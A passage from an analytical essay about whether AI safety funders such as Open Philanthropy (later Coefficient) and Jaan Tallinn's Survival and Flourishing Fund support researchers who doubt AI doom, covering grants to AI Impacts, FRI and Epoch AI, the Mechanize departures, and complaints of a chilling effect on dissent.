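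AI Impacts kept receiving money after she published the essay. Open Philanthropy's general support grant in 2023 was $620,000 over two years, compared with $364,893 the year before, and Open Philanthropy also paid for the expert survey. In the second half of 2023, AI Impacts got $179,000 from Tallinn and $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). Any harm the essay did to AI Impacts' standing with these funders wasn't enough to stop them from giving. They might have given more without it, or they might have liked the second essay enough to make up for the first.

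The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and other well-known pessimists work, received Tallinn's and the Future of Life Institute's grants on behalf of AI Impacts. The $50,000 from 2020 also went through MIRI, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support*. MIRI was therefore helping to pay for work that tested the case for pessimism, although it was far more pessimistic than most of the field.

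AI Impacts has also depended less on a single donor than Epoch has. EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* records that by July 2022 the group had received more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest donor, $250,000 from the Future Fund, a little over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share was less than a fifth of the total, but this apparently excludes its June 2022 grant. It gave another $1.3 million from that month on. Even with several donors, AI Impacts told potential donors that it didn't yet have enough money to last through 2023.

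When Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, its list of grants to AI Impacts had none after those from 2023. By then the two-year grant should have been running out. The list doesn't show whether AI Impacts asked for more money and was turned down, or didn't ask.

### One enthusiastic evaluator

Tallinn's fund has a grant process that could suit doubters better than Coefficient's. Each evaluator on its panel estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, depending on how much the applicant has already been given. Software then goes through the evaluators in turn, allocating each one's next portion of money to the applicant where that evaluator thinks it would do the most good. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explained that this process tends to favour applicants that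 at least one evaluator is excited about over those that the whole panel finds acceptable.

Suppose five of six evaluators think a study of weaknesses in the case for AI doom is worthless, and the sixth thinks it is the best proposal in the round. The fund's method lets the sixth evaluator give the study money from their own share, whereas it would probably get nothing if the software averaged their scores. At Coefficient, the outcome depends much more on a single investigator.

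The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that about 90% of the $34 million in that round followed the preferences of individual evaluators, and the rest followed an average of everyone's. Two of the six evaluators on the main track were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. A doubter might have little hope of exciting them, but there were four others on that track and six more across two smaller ones. Relying on individual preferences helps a doubter only if Tallinn picks at least one evaluator who might like their work.

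The fund's published list for 2025, which covers most of the round, has no grants to Epoch, AI Impacts or FRI, but it includes two other groups that make or collect forecasts. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, got $750,000. The AI Futures Project got about $2 million, a quarter of which was conditional on other donors giving too. That group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one of its endings, kills everyone.

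Metaculus publishes whatever its users predict, and Tallinn's fund gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026, so the grants don't show that the fund pays for alarming forecasts and ignores neutral ones. A group may also be missing from one year's list because it didn't apply.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI has contributed to the debate mainly by collecting probability estimates from people who disagree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in various risks estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster, then read each other's reasons and argued about them. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

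The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, so these figures exclude another form of AI doom, in which most people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

Both medians are below the lowest estimate among Open Philanthropy's contest judges, about 5%. The comparison is loose because the judges assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 and also counted catastrophes that left people alive. But the superforecasters' figure is so low that the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. That helps explain why Schukraft considered the tournament such a good challenge to his organisation's views.

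Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament. Its $6.3 million came two months after the tournament ended, and it awarded the $75,000 prize after FRI had published the results. In February 2025, it renewed its support with $10.1 million over three years, about 60% more per year than before. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists estimating existential risks as part of the work, along with research on improving such estimates and on early warning signs.

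This is probably the best evidence in the table that a grantee can publish an unwelcome result and still get renewed. FRI had told its largest known funder that some of the world's best forecasters thought AI extinction was very unlikely, and the funder responded with a prize and a bigger grant. Two facts limit how far this generalises. FRI reported the worried experts' estimates alongside the superforecasters', so it wasn't asking anyone to accept that the risk was small. And Open Philanthropy made the 2025 grant under its forecasting programme, whose purpose is to improve predictions in general, so the grant wasn't really a test of whether the AI programme tolerates unwelcome results.

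The AI programme has also funded FRI, though with less money. In March 2023 it gave $150,000 to bring together people who disagreed about AI risk, including superforecasters and AI specialists, and find out which beliefs caused the disagreement, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Forecasting Project*. Open Philanthropy later gave $1.07 million for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects. It also gave $100,000 to test how well language models make forecasts.

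The remaining "smaller projects" in the table are two grants. One was $358,850 for work on "tripwire" tests, which are meant to detect when an AI system has become capable enough to need stronger precautions (Open Philanthropy lists this grant among its related grants). The other was $60,000 to analyse how accurate people had been in large forecasting competitions.

### How the forecasts have held up

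FRI has since compared some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts with what happened, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

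The maths result is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI improves. It is a weaker reason to distrust their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on what capable AI would try to do and whether people could stop it. The experts also underestimated AI progress, so the result doesn't simply show that the people who worried more were right.

To treat doubters fairly, funders would need to look at why each one doubts the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. If an applicant puts doom at 1% mainly because they expected AI to improve slowly, and their published forecasts have turned out badly, a grantmaker can reasonably count those forecasts against them. But an applicant who puts doom at 1% because they think alignment is easy has not made that mistake, and it would be unfair to treat the two alike.

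### Researchers who openly doubt AI doom

The three groups employ or consult people with many views, so grants to them are only indirect evidence about funding for doubters. Open Philanthropy has also funded work by individual researchers who have publicly argued against AI doom or a main premise of the case for it. Four examples follow.

| Researcher | Institution | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
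| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI | $2,642,273 over four years | Interpretability |
| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas at Austin | $1,650,000 over three years | AI safety and computational complexity |
| Arvind Narayanan | Princeton University | $863,143 | A benchmark for AI research and development |
| Robin Hanson | George Mason University | $277,435 over three years | Scenarios for how AI might develop |

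Belrose is the clearest optimist of the four. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), she and Quintin Pope, one of the contest winners, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers can inspect and change everything inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. Her Open Philanthropy grant was for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and also let her hire other researchers. She was therefore running a small research programme, not just working on a worried person's project.

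Interpretability is easy for the two sides to agree on, though. A pessimist may want better tools for looking inside a model because it could have hidden, dangerous plans, and an optimist who expects to find no such plans will want those tools too. A grantmaker could approve Belrose's work without considering, or even knowing, her p(doom).

The same goes for Aaronson, who estimates the risk at 2%. Good Ventures describes his grant as funding work on several topics where AI safety overlaps with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require. He could do that work well whether he thought the risk was 2% or 50%.

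Narayanan's grant bears more directly on the disagreement. With his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, he wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. His grant from Open Philanthropy paid for a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research and development. This matters to anyone who fears a sudden leap in capabilities, because such a leap could come from AI systems building better AI systems.

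The money came from a call for proposals to test AI agents on realistic tasks. In that call, Open Philanthropy said existing benchmarks couldn't settle the debate about how much language models would soon affect the world, partly because almost none of them measured the difficult, open-ended work that most professionals do. Someone who expected AI agents to fail at such work could propose just as good a test as someone who expected them to succeed, without claiming to be worried about AI. This kind of call is therefore less likely to disadvantage doubters than one that asks for a plan to reduce catastrophic risk.

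Hanson's grant, the oldest and smallest, did the most to fund the development of a rival view. He had argued with Yudkowsky for years about whether a single AI system was likely to improve suddenly and take over. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* dates the award to June 2016. Hanson was to study a future in which AI is built up steadily from many separate pieces of software and no single company or country ends up in control. Open Philanthropy hoped he would write a book about it and added funding in July 2017.

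Open Philanthropy paid Hanson for three years to work out what would happen if a central premise of the case for doom was false. Even this grant wasn't for arguing that AI is safe. A world with many powerful AI systems could still go badly, and a worried funder would want to understand it. Open Philanthropy also made the grant a decade ago, when its AI programme was small and many of its current staff hadn't joined.

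Hanson's original grant, the contest prizes and FRI's prize add up to about $577,000. Of the awards described so far, these most clearly paid for challenges to the usual case for worry, though the contest would also have rewarded arguments for more worry. The other doubters got several times as much for work that worried people also wanted. A researcher who thinks AI doom is very unlikely therefore seems to have a better chance of getting funding for a useful tool or test than for arguing that the risk is low.

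These grants show that Coefficient sometimes funds doubters or the groups that employ them. Some of the grants are large, and Coefficient renewed FRI's funding after a result that challenged Coefficient's views. But the table would list the same four researchers whether five or fifty equally good doubters had applied, so it doesn't show how often Coefficient turns doubters down.

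## What happened when Epoch AI's staff disagreed with its funders' worldview?

Several Epoch AI researchers openly doubted much of what worried Coefficient, their funder. In April 2025 some of them left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to have AI do all human work, and people who feared AI doom asked why safety donors had been paying these researchers' salaries.

### A forecasting group close to its funder

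Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers collecting data on AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It became an organisation the next year with seven founding members. Jaime Sevilla was its director and Tamay Besiroglu its associate director. At launch, Epoch described its work as a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy was one of its two advisers. The founders wanted to find out when and how transformative AI would arrive, and they hoped grantmakers, among others, would use the answers. Open Philanthropy therefore both funded Epoch and used its research.

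In those days Epoch's staff sometimes held things back for safety reasons. One of them recalled at least three occasions when they dropped a project or cut something from an article to avoid drawing attention to it.

Over the next few years, some staff developed their own outlook. Its best-known advocates were Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also commented on the interest-rate essay in Open Philanthropy's contest. They expected AI to improve gradually and eventually produce explosive economic growth, but later than many in the field thought. In early 2025, one of the three put human-level AI 30 to 40 years away. They were also optimistic about alignment and worried about too much regulation.

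Erdil and Besiroglu explained their late forecast dates in a podcast interview. They argued that an AI can be very intelligent and still be unable to do much, because a lot of work requires seeing and handling physical things, and a lot of science requires slow experiments. They also argued that developers would need far more computing power than they had.

Erdil argued for optimism about alignment by comparing AI systems with employees. A company can only choose among the workers who apply, and their interests will never quite match its own. But it can train an AI system to have the preferences it wants, so this old management problem might disappear. A pessimist would reply that Erdil assumes training reliably produces the preferences developers intend, which is the point in dispute.

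These three count as doubters because they are confident about alignment. They also thought faster progress was good. One admirer who disagreed with them was glad that Epoch had become a place where people could develop such ideas without having to defend their starting points every time. But someone on the other side recalled telling Sevilla that he expected advanced AI fairly soon, and thought Sevilla reacted with something closer to disgust than curiosity.

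### Why Epoch said little about risk

Some time before the departures, a critic publicly asked what donors like Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn were getting for their money. Epoch told investors what was holding AI back and built tests that AI companies could aim for. In its latest podcast, Epoch had discussed at length how AI might replace workers within five to ten years, without mentioning that this could be dangerous.

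Sevilla answered at length. He said he was speaking for himself, hadn't cleared the reply with colleagues, and might be describing decisions in terms other managers wouldn't endorse.

Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about AI risk or work publicly on measuring it. They disagreed about how large the risk was, which made it hard to speak for the organisation. They also thought the subject would put off sceptics, and the evidence was too weak for them to feel comfortable writing about it. When some people told Sevilla they hoped Epoch would gain influence and then use it to warn the public, he told them not to expect that.

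Epoch's managers kept quiet about the dangers of AI partly to keep the attention of sceptics. This is nearly the reverse of the usual worry about safety funding, which is that grantees will hide their doubts from anxious donors. If Sevilla's account is right, Epoch's wider audience influenced what it said about risk more than its main funder did.

Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly to get evidence for its own staff's models of how AI would develop. Two senior people there had particularly praised a paper on algorithmic progress (improvements that let developers get more out of the same computing power) because they could use its results directly. They also wanted solid evidence for policy debates, such as whether AI could rapidly improve its own software. Sevilla said that Epoch had complete editorial control and that he had turned down topics suggested by Open Philanthropy's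 staff that didn't fit his plans.

This is only the grantee's account, but it is a counterexample to Open Philanthropy's worry that grantees follow its suggestions against their better judgment. Grantees can probably refuse more easily when the funder needs their data.

Epoch stayed silent, but Sevilla's personal view was that the risk was serious and worth preparing for, though he had become more sceptical over the previous two years. AI had developed more gradually than he once expected, he had seen how society was reacting to it, and he had taken part in several attempts to assess the risk. He worried less about a violent AI takeover than about a few people controlling AI, or ordinary humans slowly losing their share of the world's wealth. He leaned towards slightly faster development, partly so that his parents and friends could benefit from it, though he called his beliefs brittle and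 said he felt very nervous about this.

After Mechanize launched, he put the point more starkly. He said he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk 100 times smaller. The 15% was hypothetical and isn't necessarily his own estimate. His reasoning is close to Nick Bostrom's argument about people now alive.

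Sevilla insisted that none of this was Epoch's position. He said the staff ranged from very worried to sceptical and that nobody dismissed the risk, but that the more charismatic and outspoken people tended to be sceptical. So anyone who knew Epoch only from its podcast would have thought it more optimistic than it was.

### The departures

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize on 17 April. The company would build simulated workplaces where AI agents practise jobs, along with tests of how well they do them. AI developers could use these to train agents by trial and error to handle long, messy tasks. The founders pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year in total. They expected full automation to bring great abundance and wanted it "as soon as possible".

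This is consistent with their late forecasts, since someone can think that full automation is decades away and still want to bring it closer. The founders also expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy, so they started there.

Besiroglu's announcement drew an angry response. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. Someone else took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the development of more capable AI. Besiroglu defended the company's plans, saying that wages could rise as people moved into roles AI couldn't fill, and that even if wages fell, people would have other income, such as rents, dividends and government support.

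The suspicion about Epoch's research had some basis. Epoch had tried out tests of AI on software engineering and remote work, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), and Mechanize planned to build tests of AI on office work. Less than four weeks before the launch, all three Mechanize founders had also co-written an Epoch report that modelled the economics of automation. One critic suspected that Open Philanthropy's money had supported early work on the company through the founders' salaries. He looked for evidence that they had been building anything like Mechanize's product at Epoch but found none, and he agreed that Open Philanthropy hadn't knowingly funded Mechanize.

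Three founders signed the announcement, but Epoch later said that Besiroglu and three other employees had left for the company. Barnett had already left by the launch. Dyos reported that Besiroglu and Erdil would stay at Epoch for about another month. Epoch shared the announcement on social media and wished the founders well, which some critics took as approval.

In June, Sevilla wrote that Epoch's official position was that it was not "a company incubator", but that it was natural for staff to leave and start things of their own. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to create Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Sevilla wrote that Epoch was happy to employ people with different beliefs as long as they served its mission, and would part ways with them when they no longer did. If former staff wanted to make money from work they had done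 at Epoch, it might negotiate a fair price. Epoch also encouraged its staff to share their own opinions.

### The view and the company

Someone could object to Mechanize without minding that Epoch employed optimists. Barnett's critics had been reading his arguments for years, and even some who found them confusing said that Epoch did excellent research. Then in April, the three founders, who had previously only argued that faster automation would be good, began trying to cause it.

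Sevilla's case is a good test of whether people objected only to the company. He didn't join Mechanize and stayed at a nonprofit that published most of its work, but people criticized him too after he explained his views. Some said that wanting faster AI for the sake of his own relatives went against effective altruism's principle of giving everyone's interests equal weight. His defenders replied that hardly any effective altruists fully follow that principle, and that many people who want to slow AI down are thinking of their own children. One of them said nobody would have complained about Sevilla loving his family if he had been more worried about AI. That seems largely right, and it suggests that some of the anger was about his views on AI.

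Others objected that Epoch might have changed what it stood for. In February 2023 it had been raising money to last until September 2025. One commenter suggested that if donors gave believing Epoch was focused on safety, and it was spending the money after its leaders had become more sceptical, perhaps it should offer to return what was left. The commenter didn't claim that Epoch had misled anyone, and noted that donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Another observed that Barnett had been very open about his opinions, so a funder who was worried about them could have asked. Sevilla said he had tried to be open too, but he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took time.

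### Should forecasters share their funders' values?

Soon after the launch, one forum writer argued that safety-funded forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. People in the field talk freely to forecasters, he said, and would stop if they thought the forecasters might use what they learned to start an AI company. He also thought employers should consider more than the work someone does for them, because people who leave keep the skills and standing the job gave them. A funder deciding whether to support Epoch again would now have to count Mechanize among the results.

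He agreed that forecasters needed a range of views to correct each other's biases, and he wasn't asking Epoch to hire only people who expected AI soon. He said he might want to help a wise and honest person whose opinions were the opposite of his own. But when he couldn't be sure of someone's character, he wanted the employer to consider whether the person shared its values.

An Epoch employee replied that this would lead to an intellectual bubble, and that it would be bad for people in AI safety to rely on forecasts made only by committed safety advocates. Another critic of the proposal argued that if a group hires only people who already believe that human-level AI is close and dangerous, its forecasts will repeat those beliefs, and readers will learn nothing from finding that the group is worried.

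This is a strong argument against hiring for agreement about AI timelines or risk. It is a weaker argument against hiring for caution, since some people expect AI to arrive late and still don't want to speed it up. Epoch could have hired some of them and kept a wide range of timelines. But it would then have had fewer people who thought alignment was easy, since they have the least reason to be cautious, and it needed them for its forecasts to reflect the whole debate.

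The forum writer preferred to hire people with all sorts of beliefs and set rules about what they could do afterwards. He compared this with the duties of doctors and lawyers, who are limited in how they can use what clients tell them. One objection was that those duties cover particular facts learned in confidence, and nobody had shown that the founders of Mechanize had misused any. A broader rule against using one's experience in ways a former employer would dislike would also apply to people who left OpenAI over safety and then criticised it. Others doubted that a contract barring people from founding an AI company would be legal, or that anyone with unusual views would sign one. When pressed to say what the founders had misused, the forum writer answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI, which is a complaint about the company and not about a breach of trust.

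Another suggestion was that Epoch should have hired these people without putting one of them in a senior position. But Besiroglu had been associate director from the beginning, so Epoch would have needed a different founding team.

Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't reliably stop people from founding AI companies. One critic feared that Mechanize would be another Anthropic, whose founders had links to effective altruism and went on to make AI more capable. But Anthropic's founders took the risk seriously, so an employer that rejected applicants who weren't worried about AI would not have rejected them. It would mostly have rejected people who share the views of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, and most of those people will never start a company.

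Other critics blamed the funders. One thought that people had misunderstood Epoch's values, and that donors should look at everything an organisation does, not just its proposal. Donors who did this could avoid surprises like Mechanize, but an applicant with a good proposal could then lose a grant because of what their colleagues believed.

Someone else pointed out that optimists can find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. Mechanize had wealthy investors within days of its launch. Pessimists who want to stop AI get fewer offers like that. So there may be few optimists among grantees partly because the best of them can earn more elsewhere.

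### The grants before and after

The forum writer had predicted that the affair would probably make fundraising harder for Epoch. Eighteen months later, Coefficient gave Epoch $22.7 million, by far its largest grant to the organization.

The $8.5 million grant before that is poor evidence of how Coefficient reacted to Mechanize. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, without giving a day. Coefficient usually investigates a grant for one to three months, so its staff had probably decided before they knew about the company, unless the founders had told them privately.

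It is better evidence of how Coefficient felt about the views. Barnett had long been public about his, and in January 2025 Sevilla had called slowing down AI development a mistake. Another dispute arose that month over FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test for AI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of its questions, and could see the solutions to most of them. Epoch AI later admitted it had been wrong to tell contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. In March, Open Philanthropy paid $70,000 to improve the test. So before the Mechanize affair, Open Philanthropy had already shown that it would pay for work that an AI company found useful, at a group whose director wanted faster progress.

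Epoch AI's donations during the rest of 2025 don't clearly show how donors reacted. Its *2025 impact report* (2026) says Epoch raised over $10 million that year, but about $9.8 million of the donations on Epoch's list arrived by the end of April. Only three listed donations came later that year, two of $100,000 or less and one of undisclosed size. Donors may have been hesitating, or Epoch may just have had enough money for the time being.

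Coefficient's next grant, in March 2026, was for a public tracker of AI data centres. That grant is weak evidence of tolerance, because someone who distrusted Epoch's outlook could still have wanted the tracker. The October grant is better evidence, because it was for general support. Coefficient has given Epoch about $26 million since April 2025, compared with about $22 million in the previous three years. Tallinn gave $600,000 just before the dispute, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund has given slightly more than that since.

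The October grant was about 2.7 times as large as the one from April 2025, but that isn't a sign of special favour, because Coefficient expected its total AI safety giving to grow about two and a half times between 2025 and 2026. Epoch roughly kept its share of a growing budget, which is still a good result for a group whose critics had asked donors to reconsider supporting it.

There is little sign that Epoch earned the renewal by becoming more worried about AI, or by saying it had. Sevilla still runs it, and Epoch AI's page *Jaime Sevilla* now lists him as chief executive officer. Epoch still promises to be impartial. In the autumn of 2026 it was writing about the falling price of AI, Huawei's chances of catching up with Nvidia, and whether there would be enough work for all the AI agents that new data centres could run. This is much what Sevilla had said people should expect. Epoch also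 announced no new test of applicants' beliefs.

Some well-known people who worry about AI risk are involved with Epoch, though. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* names Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2027*, as a research adviser. It also lists Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, in a group that is presumably the board of directors, since Sevilla and the head of operations are listed again there. Davidson had advised Epoch since 2022, but it isn't clear whether Kokotajlo and Cotra became involved before or after the dispute.

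The biggest change was that by October 2026 the three people whose views had caused most of the trouble no longer worked at Epoch. Coefficient had shown that it wouldn't punish an organisation for what its former staff did, and that it would keep funding one whose director had said he wanted faster AI. But it never had to decide whether to give $22.7 million to a group whose second-in-command, Besiroglu, had said he wanted to build Mechanize.

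Epoch also produced data and research that people worried about AI wanted. Sevilla noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay about the approach of superintelligence, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both. If Coefficient had stopped funding Epoch, Coefficient's own staff would have lost data that they used in their forecasts. A lone researcher who wants a year's salary to argue that alignment is easy has no such leverage, because a reviewer who rejects the application loses only an argument that the reviewer probably already thinks is wrong.

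## Does dependence on a few funders discourage dissent?

A researcher without Epoch's leverage may decide not to disagree with Coefficient in public. A chilling effect exists when people withhold criticism because they expect to lose money or work over it, even if they are wrong. People in the field have complained of one since at least 2021, but most of them say it discourages criticism of effective altruism or its donors, and few say it discourages doubts about AI doom.

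### Silence without a threat

Suppose a research group spends $1 million a year, all of it from one funder, and its director has drafted an essay arguing that the funder exaggerates the danger from AI. She is almost sure the funder would renew the grant anyway, but she thinks there is a 2% chance that publishing the essay would lose her the money. That is an expected loss of $20,000 for an essay that earns nothing, and if the grant ended, her employees would lose their jobs over something they didn't write. She could sensibly decide not to publish, even though nobody has threatened her and the real chance of losing the grant may be zero.

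She would have less to fear if five funders each paid a fifth of her budget. Offending one would cost her $200,000, and she could ask the other four to make up the difference. But this only helps if the funders form their opinions separately. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 70 full-time staff for AI safety at Coefficient, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation, the three funders its compilers expect to give the most in 2026. With so few staff at these funders, an applicant might expect a bad reputation with one to reach the others.

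A second funder doesn't always increase a project's total funding. One applicant was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy around the start of 2023 when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the project $200,000. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the project's lower budget, minus that $200,000. The applicant thought this was wrong and later regretted not pushing back harder. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that it wasn't good to deduct the full amount of other funders' grants after agreeing to fund a project.

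A forum user made the story public but wouldn't name the project, partly because she didn't want to hurt its chances with Open Philanthropy. She withdrew her suggestion that Open Philanthropy had gone back on a promise, because she had misunderstood the order of events. Applicants who hear about funders second-hand can easily end up like her, worrying about a funder's reaction to a complaint that is partly mistaken.

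People who get no explanation from a funder have to guess at its reasons, and even an ordinary unanswered message is hard to interpret. Another forum user recorded his private messages to Open Philanthropy's staff, who had answered 22 of 42 by April 2024. He considered this reasonably responsive, but a doubter who got no reply might well think their opinions were the reason.

Guesses like these are hard to correct, because an applicant who leaves out a criticism and gets the grant never learns whether she could have left it in. The public record shows only a successful application. The funder can truthfully say that it has never refused anyone for dissenting, and its staff may conclude that their grantees mostly agree with them.

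### Cremer and Kemp

The best-known complaint came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, whose 2021 paper examined how scholars study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", mixed moral values into its analysis of risk and could lead to conclusions that made a catastrophe more likely. They wanted the field to be more diverse and more democratic.

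Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, according to a forum post Cremer wrote about its reception. The pair had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer said that many were helpful, but others accused the pair of bad intentions or tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear that the paper would offend important funders. Some of these people were senior scholars, who said in private that critics of central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

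She also wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She reported no refused grant, so her evidence is private testimony about what other people feared. Losing collaborators did real harm, but colleagues caused it rather than funders. Those colleagues had a motive if they expected a funder to hold the paper against a whole institution, because their own salaries would be at risk. An employer or a mentor can discourage dissent in this way without the funder hearing about it.

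Several funders replied under the post. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, said he was sorry and offered to help find money for in-depth critiques of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker wrote that such criticism wouldn't count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Someone from Open Philanthropy was glad Cremer and Kemp had published, and said whoever had told them funders would be upset didn't speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, said EA Funds was also interested in paying for critiques.

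If the funders meant their replies, the senior scholars had been trying to suppress a paper on behalf of people who were happy to see it published. That would be a clear case of a chilling effect without punishment. But the replies are weak evidence of how funders treat critics who apply for money, because it is easy for a grantmaker to be gracious in public.

Not everyone thought critics deserved this protection. A commenter called Rubi found the paper poorly argued and asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Rubi agreed that it would be a terrible sign if people lost funding for challenging the dominant view, but thought it perfectly fair if they lost it for making bad challenges. Rubi also said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would cause harm if people believed them. Others objected strongly, and one said funding shouldn't depend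 on agreeing with the funder.

If funders acted on Rubi's argument, people who doubt AI doom would be hurt most. A grantmaker convinced of the danger could think a persuasive case for worrying less would do more harm than a clumsy one, and so have more reason to reject the better writer. None of the funders who replied to Cremer endorsed this reasoning.

Cremer and Kemp criticised how the field studied existential risks, but they didn't argue in the paper that AI doom was unlikely. One option they raised was to stop developing artificial general intelligence, which many pessimists also want. The paper's reception is therefore better evidence of how people respond to criticism of the field's leading figures than of how they respond to doubts that AI is dangerous.

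In a later essay for Vox, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer quoted people who had told her privately that they couldn't voice their doubts openly. One described the movement as "a weird ideological cartel" in which it was a waste of time to disagree with those in power. These accounts make it less likely that her own experience was a fluke, but people unhappy with a movement are more likely than contented ones to write to its best-known critic.

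### The anonymous critics

In January 2023, two months after FTX went bankrupt, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs published a long list of proposed reforms to effective altruism. They wrote in *Doing EA Better* (2023) that many people agreed with much of the list but had kept quiet to protect their careers, their access to the movement's events and their chances of future funding. They gave the same reasons for staying anonymous.

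They set out the argument about funding in an extract posted that February, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023). They argued that the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, such as a suggestion to rate some project 12% higher, but resisted "deep" criticism, which targeted powerful people or suggested that the movement was getting something fundamental wrong. Arguing that the case for AI doom is mistaken would count as deep criticism by this definition, although the authors were more concerned with power, expertise and politics.

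ConcernedEAs accepted that funders were sincere when they promised not to punish disagreement, but still thought it rational to shelve any project that might look like a deep critique. They saw few unorthodox projects get funded, and grantmakers seemed to them to share the same background and opinions. They described close friendships between donors and leading scholars. They had also seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because its authors weren't "value-aligned" (committed enough to the movement's goals), and wondered what those grantmakers said in private. They expected news of a heretical application to spread until no funder in the movement would support the applicant.

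ConcernedEAs called this "contextual evidence", which is fair, since it is an inference and not a record of refusals. Part of it is also weakened by their belief that people with unorthodox ideas shelve them before applying. If so, few grants will go to unorthodox projects however open-minded the grantmakers are. The public remarks about value alignment are better evidence of hostility, but ConcernedEAs didn't say who made them.

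Their strongest example was an essay submitted to a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its author warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried, and used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career. The essay didn't win a prize. Someone else posted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but other users voted it down heavily and its author eventually deleted it. After FTX collapsed, both warnings looked justified. The example shows how much a movement can lose when people are nervous about criticising a donor. However, nobody has shown that a funder punished either writer, and neither was writing about AI.

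One commenter asked which major critiques had seriously harmed their authors, apart from the disputed case of Cremer and Kemp. The commenter had written a critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell that seemed to count as deep. ConcernedEAs answered that there were few examples because a chilling effect stops people from publishing. That is reasonable, but it means the lack of examples supports neither side. ConcernedEAs also pointed to several people in the comments who said they had stayed silent because they feared losing funding or access to the community.

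Others thought ConcernedEAs had confused fear with disagreement. Many of ConcernedEAs' proposals came from the political left, and one critic suspected that people in the movement had read anti-capitalist critiques and found them bad. Another critic, who had written about the movement's culture under a pseudonym, said that spreading funding among more donors wouldn't have persuaded them to use their real name. They suggested that some people use pseudonyms for personal reasons, and feel free to because the forum takes pseudonymous criticism seriously. If so, counting pseudonyms would overstate how many people fear funders.

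Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, also replied. He said the organisation tried to judge applicants by what they had done and what they proposed, without penalising them for beliefs it didn't share. He said it was much more likely to refuse someone for a lack of results, or for a proposal that didn't fit its goals, than for an unwelcome opinion. But he understood why people whose work suited only one funder would feel that their position was fragile and that they had to be careful. He didn't know of a promising way to spread the decisions among more people, and asked for specific suggestions.

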